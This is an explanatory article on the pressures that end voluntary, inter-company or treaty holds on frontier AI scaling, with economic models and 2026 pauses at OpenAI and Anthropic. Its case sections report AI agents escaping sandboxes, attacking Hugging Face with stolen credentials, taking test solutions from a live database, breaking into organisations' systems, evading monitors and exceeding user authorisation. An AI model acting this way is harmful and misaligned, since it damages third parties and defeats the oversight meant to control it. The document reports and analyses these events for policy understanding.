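# Domestic commercial and political pressure to resume frontier AI scaling

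## What a hold on frontier AI is, and who can end it

A hold on frontier AI is a deliberate limit on increasing the capabilities of frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. In 2026 a few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. One company can set a hold for itself, several can agree on one, or a government can impose one by law or treaty. Some AI safety plans depend on a hold in which a company or country stops strengthening its best models for months or years while research on controlling them catches up.

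Until recently, the idea came mostly from critics of the industry. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that by July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework that could slow AI development. In September, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed limits on the rate of progress at all frontier companies, including his own, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). According to WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026), the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Microsoft also said they favoured some slowing but did not agree on how to do it, and President Trump opposed it.

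If a hold begins, somebody must keep it going despite pressure from investors who expect revenue, employees who came to build stronger models, officials who worry about China, and legislators who face elections. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that researchers have written much more about the restrictions themselves than about how they would end.

### Scaling, and what a hold stops

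Developers make models more capable mainly by scaling, which means using more computing power, data and research effort to train them. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns general abilities from a large amount of data, mostly by predicting the next piece of a text. In reinforcement learning (RL), a later stage, the model attempts tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds, such as when a program it wrote passes its tests.

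A hold can apply to either stage, or to the testing and release that follow. When OpenAI slowed down in August 2026, it stopped RL for two weeks on models meant for release and put its largest planned RL run on hold, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI said it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling," as quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. A pause is a hold in which one company stops some of its own training, testing or releases for a time, while most of its machines stay in use.

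Chips stay in use during a hold because companies have other uses for them. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan models a pause between two countries that stops capability research but lets companies keep using their computing power to serve customers and do safety research. Gan assumes that the stock of chips keeps doubling every six months during the pause. After a year, a company would own four times the computing power it started with but have no stronger model.

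Better methods also raise capability without any extra chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty, estimates that the number of operations needed to train a model to a given level has historically fallen by a factor of three each year. So a fixed legal cap on computing power allows more capable models over time. Whoever runs the hold has to keep lowering the cap to stop capability from rising, and opponents can fight each reduction as a new decision.

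### Three kinds of hold

The simplest hold is a pause by one company, since nobody else has to agree to it. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith says a company may "burn a lead", spending its head start on safety work without falling behind its competitors, or it may drop out of the race and accept that it will fall behind. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes only for himself, acknowledges that both options are limited, because a lead gives a company no more time than the length of the lead, and the companies that carry on still create the danger. OpenAI's pause of September 2026 lasted 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

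An agreement among companies removes the fear of slowing down alone, but it carries antitrust risk. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a joint promise to slow down can look like an agreement among competitors to restrict output, which exposes them to liability under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Amodei therefore asked for a waiver that would let companies discuss joint limits on pace. The Trump administration called the industry's request "moat-digging", meaning that the leading companies want protection from challengers, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026).

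Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrower exemption. It would let companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. That list does not include a joint limit on pace. Four consumers have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over an alleged deal to slow down, claiming it would delay improvements to the subscriptions they pay for, WKAR reports.

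A law or treaty binds everyone it covers. Within one country, Carlsmith imagines a regulator that is not part of the race. A company would submit a safety case, a documented argument that its next step is safe, and could not proceed until the regulator approved. Amodei had moved in this direction by June 2026. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he wanted government to have the power to block dangerous systems.

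One of the most detailed schemes for a hold between countries is Plan A, from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group's *AI 2040* presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that the United States and China would track down nearly all existing chips, confine them to data centres that both sides inspect, and raise a shared ceiling on capability at the same time and rate.

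### Why stop at a chosen level

A hold that comes too early may achieve little. Amodei argues that this was true in 2023, when campaigners first called for a pause, because models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very effectively. Studying them would have taught researchers little about alignment, the problem of making AI do what its developers intend. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two before they reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

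A more ambitious version has AI models do the alignment research. Human alignment researchers are scarce and slow, so Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, wants to use AI labour, a project he calls "AI for AI safety". The project is a bet that models can be strong enough to do useful alignment research while still being too weak to cause a catastrophe if poorly aligned.

Plan A aims for the top of that band. In its timeline, as Gan summarises it, the two countries reach their agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 at the level of top human experts and restart in 2040. Astral Codex Ten says the plan pauses no higher than this because developers would not yet have to trust the models. Developers would keep the models in guarded data centres, watched by people and other AIs, with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. With enough care, these measures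 might contain an AI as capable as a human genius, but the plan's backers do not expect them to contain a superintelligence, an AI far beyond the best humans at every kind of thinking.

In the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, described a plan to build the controls first, then make expert-level models honest and cooperative, then have vast numbers of them design systems that people can understand more fully or even prove safe. If the research fails, the pause may continue indefinitely. In practice, though, he does not expect people to solve these problems in time.

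People disagree about whether the band exists. Carlsmith reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think today's human researchers are not clever enough to solve alignment, and that the two would instead use the time to enhance human intelligence, which Carlsmith expects to take more than a decade. Others fear that alignment research on real models would itself produce breakthroughs in capability. Carlsmith answers, in part, that he doubts a hold could last for decades, partly because members may pull out when their leaders change, so he wants to use whatever time there is for alignment research. He also prefers a series of gates, with safety standards at each new level of capability, to one long stop. That design seems more workable, though it gives opponents a decision to contest at every gate.

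### Why such a hold is exposed at home

The benefit of a hold is that it prevents an accident. Gan's worked example uses numbers from the AI Futures Project as a scenario, not an estimate. In that scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent if developers go at full speed from models that automate AI engineering to models that surpass human scientists in every field, and about 40 percent if government caps the risk. That would be a large gain, but nobody could observe it. Even at full speed, one run in four ends without a catastrophe, so shareholders and voters who see a quiet year under a hold can't tell whether the hold prevented a disaster or there was none to prevent.

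The timing of the danger makes a hold harder to argue for. Gan places three quarters of the danger in the last three months of an 18-month sprint. A hold that starts before then means giving up products people can already picture to avoid a danger they have seen little of.

Safety measures predictably make frontier research slower and more expensive. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's stricter security standards caused significant costs and delays to its frontier research, and that its new monitoring adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing power used by the monitored work. Accidents, when they happen, add pressure to slow down. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Amodei cites the incident as one of his two reasons for slowing down, though he concedes that it is easy to dismiss because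 nobody was hurt.

The other weakness is that a model good at alignment research is also good at building its successor. The first reason Amodei gives for slowing down is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable systems with little or, at the extreme, no human work. Gan assumes that, with the same computing power, capability research is ten times as fast with models at the top-expert level as with models from the start of the period. Stopping at a higher level therefore improves alignment research but also increases what whoever restarts stands to gain.

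Gan's assumptions also suggest that a held company might have more idle chips than its safety researchers can use well. A company at full speed gives 50 percent of its computing power to capability research and 5 percent to safety. The speed of safety learning, relative to normal, is ½ + ½√(*s*/0.05), where *s* is the share of computing power that goes to safety research. If the company moves all of its capability share to safety, *s* rises from 0.05 to 0.55, but safety learning runs only about 2.2 times as fast. Gan chose the formula for illustration, so the exact figure means little. But if returns do fall off in roughly this way, the company's managers will have spare chips and a model that could run on them. Serving more customers would use part of the surplus.

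### Who can end a hold

A pivotal actor is a person or group whose change of mind is enough to end a hold. In a company that has paused on its own, the chief executive can usually order the restart. The board can order it too, or appoint a chief executive who will, and in an ordinary corporation the shareholders elect the board. Investors, suppliers and employees cannot order a restart, but they can put pressure on leaders who refuse by withholding money, withholding chips or leaving. Legal risk adds to the pressure, since Holland & Knight lists directors' fiduciary duties and private lawsuits among the risks of joining a pacing agreement. Amodei has promised outside evaluators employee-like access to Anthropic, but in his outline they verify and report, with no veto over a restart.

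Any large member of an agreement among companies can end it by pulling out, because each slowed down on the understanding that the others would. The employees who signed the July petition made the same point, saying that no company can slow down alone under "intense competitive pressure" (quoted in Axios). A judge could also end the agreement by ruling it illegal.

More parties can end a hold that rests on American law or a treaty. The president directs the agencies that enforce it and can veto bills that would strengthen it, and presidents have taken the country out of treaties without asking Congress. Congress can repeal a statute, but that takes majorities in both chambers and the president's signature, or two thirds of each chamber to override a veto. It can more easily let the law expire or cut the money for inspectors. It can also use preemption, a federal law's power to override state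 laws on the same matter, to replace a strict state rule with a weak national one. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* opposes preemption unless the federal law is at least as strong as the company's own proposals.

Agencies can end a hold more quietly by approving one safety case after another. Courts can strike down a regulation or narrow the legal authority for it.

Which of these people matters most depends on the exit clause. Finke surveyed treaties from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Montreal Protocol and found none with criteria that would void it entirely. They deal mainly with a single state that wants to leave before the goal is met. If an AI agreement instead ran for a fixed term, whoever could block its renewal would matter most, and Finke expects that developers who foresee its end would spend the last part of the term preparing to scale up. If it allowed more training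 once some safety condition was met, companies with money at stake would work to satisfy the condition whether or not that served its purpose. Finke recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for continuing, with a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances.

### Pressure from inside and a rival's breach

A hold can also fail because a rival cheats, which is a problem for inspectors and intelligence services. In Gan's model, the problem worsens with time because the rival's stock of chips grows. At the start of a pause, a country six months behind would need 12 months to secretly catch up with the leader. Two years in, it would need less than six. From about month 19 in the model, the two countries can no longer deter cheating on terms both would accept.

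In that model, each country is a single player with fixed interests and no shareholders or elections. In a real country, people fight over what the national interest is, and they may end a hold long before any rival cheats.

In an example from Carlsmith, a country that rushes to superintelligence while its rival holds back runs a 50 percent risk of human extinction, compared with 10 percent if neither rushes. Rushing alone therefore adds 40 percentage points of risk, and a government that believes these figures may well prefer to hold for as long as its rival does. If a country resumes while its rival is still holding, much of the reason must be domestic. Its leaders may doubt the danger, think winning is worth the risk, or answer to people who gain from a restart.

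Proof of a breach strengthens those who already wanted to resume scaling, and suspicion alone may help them nearly as much. WKAR reports that in September 2026, before there was any agreement with China to break, opponents of an American slowdown were warning that Chinese companies would speed past American ones. Even after a clear breach, a government can choose what to resume and when. After the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in September 1961, the United States resumed underground tests within weeks but did not test in the atmosphere until April 1962.

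## How domestic pressure becomes a decision to resume

A hold costs a few companies a great deal and gives a very large number of people a little protection each, so its opponents start with an advantage in organising.

### Concentrated costs and spread-out benefits

Olson (1965) argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* that a common interest is not enough to make a large group act. Each member gets the benefit whether or not he helps to win it, and his own help makes no visible difference, so a self-interested member leaves the work to others even when everyone agrees on the goal. Large groups organise only if somebody forces members to join or offers them something extra. The American Medical Association, for example, attracted doctors with its journal and its help against malpractice suits, and gained political power as a by-product.

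Small groups organise more easily. A firm with enough at stake may pay for a whole lobbying campaign itself, and in an industry of a few firms each one notices when another stops contributing. Olson used this to explain why Washington had so many business lobbies. In an index of lobbying organisations from the late 1940s, 825 out of 1,247 represented business. He expected this advantage to matter most on questions that affect one industry. On broad national questions, business as a whole is another large group that struggles to organise.

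Suppose, with invented numbers, that a month of the hold costs each of five companies $400 million and is worth $50 to each of 100 million households. The households gain $5 billion and the companies lose $2 billion, so the hold is worth keeping. But a company that spends $10 million on lobbyists comes out $390 million ahead if they shorten the hold by a month, while a household that spends $50 opposing them uses up its entire gain without changing the outcome.

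The heads of several frontier companies have said they favour some slowing, so the concentrated interest is not united behind resuming. The costs also reach well beyond the companies, since Axios reports that about a third of American wealth is in shares tied to AI. But most people who own those shares through a pension are as unorganised as the people the hold protects, so on Olson's logic the pressure would probably come from fund managers and large investors.

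Olson also explains why the same companies may find it easier to fight a hold than to keep one. Firms asking government for a favour welcome every ally but can succeed without all of them. Restricting output together usually requires every firm in the market, because a holdout can expand and take the customers the others give up, unless its costs rise steeply as it expands. A chip shortage might have that effect in AI, since a company outside a joint hold could not immediately serve everyone's customers, but it could still train a stronger model with the chips it had.

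### A promise that is later best to break

Even a government that nobody lobbies has reason to abandon a hold it sincerely promised. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a government can make the best available decision every time and still end up with a poor policy. In one of their examples, the government would rather nobody built on a flood plain, but once people have built there, its best choice is to protect them with dams and levees. People foresee this, so they build, and the government pays for the dams and levees. A law against building would have avoided the expense.

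Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if each period's decision is the best one given what has already happened and that later decisions will be made the same way. When a government plans for two periods, the best initial plan accounts for how people's choices in the first period depend on what they expect the government to do in the second. By the second period those choices are in the past, so a government that decides afresh ignores this effect. Its policy matches the best initial plan only if expectations do not change what people do in the first period, or if that change makes no difference to society. Economists call a gap between the two "time inconsistency."

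If a government announces a two-year hold on scaling, companies that trust the announcement will move researchers to safety work and build data centres suited to serving customers. Companies that expect the government to give way after a year will keep their training teams together and stockpile chips for the restart. These stockpiles make the hold more expensive to keep, so the government becomes more likely to give way, as the companies expected. A promise to a rival country has a similar weakness. It is most useful before the rival stops training, but once the rival's chips are under seal, the country that made the promise can gain more by restarting first.

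Far-sighted leaders would not solve this. Kydland and Prescott stress that their policymaker considers the whole future. The problem arises because nothing makes a later policymaker care how expectations of his decision affected earlier choices. Stokey (2003) points out in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that it arises even without a conflict of interests, in a society of identical households.

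Many promises are broken simply because somebody else takes over. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of the 2023 US executive order that required developers of powerful models to share safety information with the government, oversight that disappeared after a change of administration. This was not time inconsistency in the strict sense, because the new leaders wanted something different from the old ones, but companies that foresee an election can prepare for either kind of reversal.

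The usual remedy is to make the promise harder to break. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which examines how the United States could credibly promise not to use an overwhelming AI advantage against its adversaries, distinguishes costly signals from foreclosure guarantees. A costly signal demonstrates intent or changes the incentives by imposing a cost, while a foreclosure guarantee makes the forbidden action difficult or impossible. To signal commitment to a hold, a company might post a bond that it forfeits if it restarts. To foreclose a restart, it might dismantle the cluster it would need. A foreclosure guarantee is much stronger, but it also prevents a restart if the hold turns out to increase the danger, which is a real possibility.

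### Terms that two tables will accept

When a hold depends on another country, the leader has to satisfy people at home and abroad at once. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, describes this as a game played at two tables. Foreign leaders sit at one table, and legislators, agencies, interest groups and the leader's own advisers sit at the other. Putnam defines a country's win-set as the set of international deals that enough people at home would accept. An agreement is possible only where the two countries' win-sets overlap.

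A small win-set can help a negotiator, who can truthfully tell the other side that his legislature would reject anything more generous. But if the win-set is too small, no deal is possible. Its size depends partly on the rules of approval. The United States requires a two-thirds Senate vote to approve a treaty, so 34 of the 100 senators can block one. It also depends on how much people would lose without an agreement. Those who would lose little are harder to satisfy, so Putnam expects self-sufficient countries to drive harder bargains.

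He also distinguishes voluntary defection, when a leader breaks a deal because he gains from breaking it, from involuntary defection, when people at home will not let him carry it out. During an AI hold, a president might want to keep inspections going but fail to get Congress to fund the inspectors. The partner country may be unable to tell which kind of defection this is, especially since a leader who wants to leave has an incentive to blame his legislature. The partner may then start preparing its own restart.

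A hold needs domestic approval for as long as it lasts. A deal with enough domestic support when it is signed can lose that support as costs accumulate, even if its text doesn't change.

Putnam's main case shows that leaders can keep a promise even when the other side has already kept its own. At the 1978 Bonn summit, Germany and Japan promised measures to speed up growth, and President Carter promised to remove controls on American oil prices. Germany and Japan enacted their measures more than six months before Carter acted, which should have given him a strong reason to back out, but he went ahead in April 1979. Backing out would have done serious political and diplomatic damage, and some of his own economic officials had wanted the policy all along. This suggests that a hold on AI scaling lasts longer when a faction inside each government wants it for domestic reasons, or when the foreign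 partner links it to something else that voters want, such as lower tariffs.

### A simple model

One inequality can combine these pressures. Actor *i* backs another month of the hold while

*R* × *Vᵢ* ≥ *Kᵢ* + *Lᵢ(t)*

*R* is how much the month reduces the chance of disaster, and *Vᵢ* is what the actor would lose in the disaster. On the other side, *Kᵢ* is what the actor gives up in each month of the hold, such as sales or votes. *Lᵢ(t)* is the expected loss to rivals who do not hold, where *t* is the number of months since the hold began.

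In this example, which uses invented numbers, each month of a hold cuts the chance of disaster by 0.1 percentage points. A company that would lose $1 trillion in the disaster therefore gains $1 billion in expected value each month. Against that, it has a carrying cost of $0.4 billion a month and a loss to rivals that is $0.2 billion in the first month and grows by $0.2 billion every month. In the third month the costs equal the gain, and after that the company wants to resume scaling.

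| Case | Monthly benefit, *R* × *V* | Monthly cost, *K* + *L(t)* | Actor turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company | $1 billion | $0.4 billion + $0.2 billion × *t* | Month 3 |
| The same company, if a rival has resumed | $1 billion | $1.2 billion + $0.2 billion × *t* | At once |
| The same company, if an accident doubles *R* | $2 billion | $0.4 billion + $0.2 billion × *t* | Month 8 |
| A whole society | $100 billion | $0.4 billion + $0.2 billion × *t* | Month 498 |

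The society, with $100 trillion to lose, waits more than 41 years. This comparison overstates the society's patience because it assumes that the hold costs the society only as much as it costs the company. If the society's costs were also 100 times as large, it too would favor resuming at month three. The company is less patient because it counts the full cost of the hold to its business but only its share of the damage from a disaster. In purely financial terms, shareholders cannot lose more than the value of their shares, however many other people the disaster harms.

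*K* depends on the period over which the actor is judged. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, works through a strict plan in which a company does only safety research for a year, then develops models at the original pace and puts all its spare computing power into safety. Customers get nothing for 30 months. The plan destroys all of the value customers would get from the company's services over two years, but only 13 percent over five. It therefore looks much worse to a manager or politician who will be judged after two years than to one who can wait for five.

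The straight line for *L* is a simplification. In the two-country model that Gan uses elsewhere, the follower initially gets 81 percent of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. This source of progress shrinks as the gap closes, so a leader that stops stays ahead for longer than its original lead. The follower needs 12 months to catch up, but only 4.4 if it starts with as much computing power as the leader, in which case *L* would rise much faster.

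The winner's advantage also affects *L*. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries deciding whether to race to superintelligence, and finds that a mutual pause is easier to sustain when that advantage is smaller. Moderate uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence also helps, because neither side can be sure that racing would be worthwhile. A technical breakthrough could therefore weaken a hold even if no rival had broken the hold.

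### Standing pressure and triggers

Standing pressure is the push to resume that builds while a hold lasts, as *K* recurs each month and *L* grows. A trigger is an event that turns this pressure into a decision. The Soviet resumption of nuclear testing in 1961 was a trigger for the United States. In the invented example, a rival's restart adds $0.8 billion to *L*, which makes the company reach its turning point immediately and moves society's from month 498 to month 494.

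A trigger ends a hold only if the pivotal actor was already close to favoring resumption. People looking back may overestimate the trigger's role, because a rival's test or a lost election has a date and leaves documents, whereas a slow loss of support may leave few. The trigger's importance depends on how long the hold would have lasted without it.

An actor may also come to favor resuming but wait to act. A chief executive who privately wants to resume in month four might keep quiet because he does not want to be the first to break a public promise. The inequality leaves out this one-time deterrent to restarting. A rival's breach can remove it by giving him somebody else to blame, even if the breach does little damage to his company. An expiry date has a similar effect, since letting a hold lapse takes less political courage than cancelling it.

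### Whose turning point counts

Adding up everyone's costs and benefits does not predict when a hold will end, because most people cannot end it. Suppose three companies would want to resume scaling at months 3, 9 and 40. Their agreement lasts three months if any one of them can end it by leaving, nine if ending it takes a majority, and 40 if all three have to agree. A campaign that persuades the most patient company to resume at month 20 would change the outcome only in the last case.

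Everyone else influences the decision by affecting a pivotal actor. An investor who threatens to withhold money raises the chief executive's *K*, and an official who warns of a secret Chinese project raises the president's estimate of *L*. Employees can push in either direction. They can raise *K* by leaving during a hold, or make a restart less attractive by threatening to leave if the company resumes.

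Ending a hold can also require different people's agreement than starting it did. The United States can join a treaty only with the consent of two thirds of the Senate, but a president may be able to withdraw from it alone.

### Where the model breaks down

Nobody can observe *R*. Gan breaks the value of a month's delay into *mA* − *w*, where *m* is the safety knowledge the month adds, *A* is the danger still ahead, and *w* is the danger of keeping the current model in use for another month. Nobody knows how productive safety research is, so *m* is unknown, and people disagree widely about *A*. Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites have medians of 5 to 10 percent, far below the 75 percent in his scenario, though the questions differ.

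This disagreement changes the answer a lot. Under Gan's assumptions about safety research, the first month of delay cuts the chance of catastrophe by about 2.9 percentage points if that chance starts at 75 percent, and by about 0.4 points if it starts at 5 percent. If *R* stayed at those levels, the company in the invented example would turn after about 12 years in the first case and a year and a half in the second.

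*R* can even be negative. In Gan's 18-month sprint, a month's delay stops helping at month 15.9 if safety research continues at its usual share of computing power. By then the current model is dangerous to keep in use, and there is less future danger for new knowledge to reduce. Delay helps until month 16.7 if the company moves its research chips to safety work, but only until month 14.8 if it uses them all to serve customers. A person who argues for resuming might therefore care a great deal about safety but believe that the hold has come too late, or that the company is wasting it.

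The actors do not calculate any of this either. A board may discuss lost sales to the nearest million without ever quantifying the risk of disaster. Some people will not trade a risk of extinction against money. People's estimates may also depend on what they stand to gain, so someone with a fortune in AI shares may find low values of *R* more convincing. A government contains many people with different estimates, so Putnam suggests treating "the state" as a plural noun. The inequality is therefore more useful for working out whether an event makes resumption more or less likely than for predicting when it will happen.

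An accident like the Hugging Face attack can reverse that push overnight, because it may raise everybody's estimate of the danger even if the danger itself hasn't changed. Axios reports that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, called the attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and said it forced the company to pause its own training. In the invented example, suppose a company turned against the hold at month three and is still arguing about a restart at month five. If an accident then doubled its estimate of *R*, it would go back to supporting the hold until month eight. If engineers repaired the specific fault, its estimate might fall again, while its carrying cost continued.

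## AI companies' pauses and pledges, and how each ended

Google built a capable chatbot before ChatGPT existed but kept it from the public. It demonstrated LaMDA, a model designed for conversation, in May 2021 and then let only small groups of outsiders try it, partly because the model sometimes made things up or gave offensive answers. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In December Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff that wrong answers would hurt Google's reputation more than a start-up's. But Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023 and opened it to the public in March. Google had not solved the problem of made-up answers, and its first advertisement for Bard included a false claim about a space telescope, but ChatGPT's success had made waiting much riskier for its business.

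### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, promising to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Under the new policy, Anthropic will delay training or release until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, but only while it has a significant lead over competitors. If it loses that lead, it can proceed without the argument. The company now relies more on published safety goals and regular reports on its models' risks.

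Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world would be less safe. It also said that a company could not put some of the strictest safeguards in place alone.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrated this kind of reasoning with numbers. A company might think that AI has an 80 percent chance of going well if it builds the technology quickly itself and a 60 percent chance if a rival does, which makes stopping look like a mistake. But this comparison assumes that stopping leaves the outcome entirely to the rival. A company that gives up only part of its lead might use the time to raise the 80 percent.

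Critics replied that a company can publish any amount of information about risk and keep training. The condition about a lead also releases Anthropic when the race is closest, which is when commercial pressure to continue is likely to be strongest. In February the company ended a promise to pause, not an actual pause, and openly gave its rivals' behaviour as a reason.

Later pledges also left the companies a lot of leeway. By June 2026 Anthropic had offered to slow down if every rival did the same. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, calls this "a pledge that never has to be kept". On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control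 of it. But as Tech Trenches points out, OpenAI set no numerical threshold, timeline or enforcement body, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether it had broken its word.

### OpenAI stops and restarts in August

OpenAI's first pause followed the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI often trains and tests its models in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that limit what the models' code can reach. OpenAI said it had let models reach an internal server to install software, and had meant most agents to work separately. But the agents found a way to share messages. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported on 26 August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the agents combined stolen login details with previously unknown software flaws and took test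 solutions from a live database.

Amodei worries less about the attack itself than about what a similar but more capable swarm could do. He thinks that within 6 to 12 months, such a swarm might be able to take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

OpenAI first stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the remaining work case by case to decide what could safely resume. On 18 August it announced the two-week RL pause and said that its largest planned run would wait for more evidence about the model's behaviour and the company's safeguards. Another reason for caution, besides the attack, was early evidence that Astra, OpenAI's next model, might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks in the company's own safety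 framework, according to Help Net Security.

OpenAI let the largest run go ahead on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The company had both set the conditions and decided that it had met them. Outsiders also could not apply "more evidence" of alignment as a standard, because it does not specify how much evidence is enough.

OpenAI had a financial reason to hurry, because its new security standards were already delaying frontier research. On 3 September, six days after the largest run went ahead, it began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers, AFP reported. The slowdown therefore didn't keep a new product off the market for long. The dates do not show that OpenAI timed the restart of training around the launch. It may have been waiting for METR's investigation, since METR's report came out two days before the restart.

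### OpenAI's 11 days in September

The second pause began when an internal research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. Reports differ on when this happened. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives 2 September, while the Press Trust of India gave 20 September. OpenAI's own post, as quoted by The Tribune, says training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which dates the start of the pause to 20 September.

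This pause was broader than the one in August. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and stopped its own staff from using them with tools. Customers could still use the models it had released. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* distinguishes those products from models in development, which may not yet have had all their safety training.

Before resuming frontier training, OpenAI cut it off from the internet and had teams of AI agents try to break out of the new environment. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and communicated with agents they were supposed to have no contact with. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, and could have let an attacker run code on other companies' systems. Brotli's developers had fixed the bug in the source code in February without knowing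 it was a security problem, but they had not released a new version (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

OpenAI patched the software, tightened its network restrictions and improved its systems for monitoring agents and shutting them down. It concluded that it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. This standard is more useful than "more evidence" because another team could repeat the attack and see whether it succeeds. However, it still allows for routes that are difficult to exploit and routes that the test agents missed.

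OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October, three weeks after it happened. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had reported several more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified the fixes.

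Outside reviewers found these weaknesses in a trial review earlier in 2026, before the September repairs. Their report shows that outsiders could find faults OpenAI had missed, but it does not show that the repairs failed. The faults became public three weeks after frontier training resumed.

### Finished models that companies kept back

While training was still paused, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, according to a 28 September Reuters report citing the Wall Street Journal. In internal tests, the model did not reliably keep to what its users had authorised.

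A developer that shelves a finished model, unlike one that delays training, has already paid to train it. It loses the sales but can use what it learned in its next model. OpenAI's decision is therefore strong evidence that safety tests can sometimes override a launch date, but weaker evidence that the company would stop making its models more capable. Its commercial and safety interests may also have both favored shelving the model in this case, since a model that exceeds its authority might drive away customers or expose OpenAI to lawsuits.

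According to Tech Trenches, Amodei said in October that Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from February to June and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. Anthropic had said in April that the model was too dangerous for the public, and an unauthorised group gained access to it the same day.

Amodei treats decisions like this as proof that Anthropic will give up revenue for safety. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company only sometimes does the right thing when that hurts its own interests, and that at other times circumstances force its decision in ways outsiders may not notice.

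### Anthropic delays its next model

Anthropic's first training pause of 2026 also followed security incidents. On 30 July, the company disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during badly configured tests. It then paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic's 31 August post describes the paused work as higher-risk reinforcement learning (RL) environments, which are simulated settings where a model practises tasks. Anthropic revealed the pause only after it ended, so outsiders could not judge the conditions for restarting while training was paused.

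No accident prompted the next delay. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers learned in training that a thief would need to copy the model. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

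Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that smaller research projects continued during the delay. Anthropic also kept selling Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, and two models released on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. But it put off the general release of some newer models until it could detect misuse more reliably.

Over the preceding months, Anthropic had also transferred dozens of technical staff from capability research to safety and security. It was now moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capability researchers, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). The company said it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

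Some readers doubted that the pause was real. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the following weeks on later stages of training anyway. This is a serious possibility, because a company can keep its chips busy with RL on models it has already pretrained. The transfer of more than 100 people is harder to explain as ordinary scheduling, though they could later transfer back.

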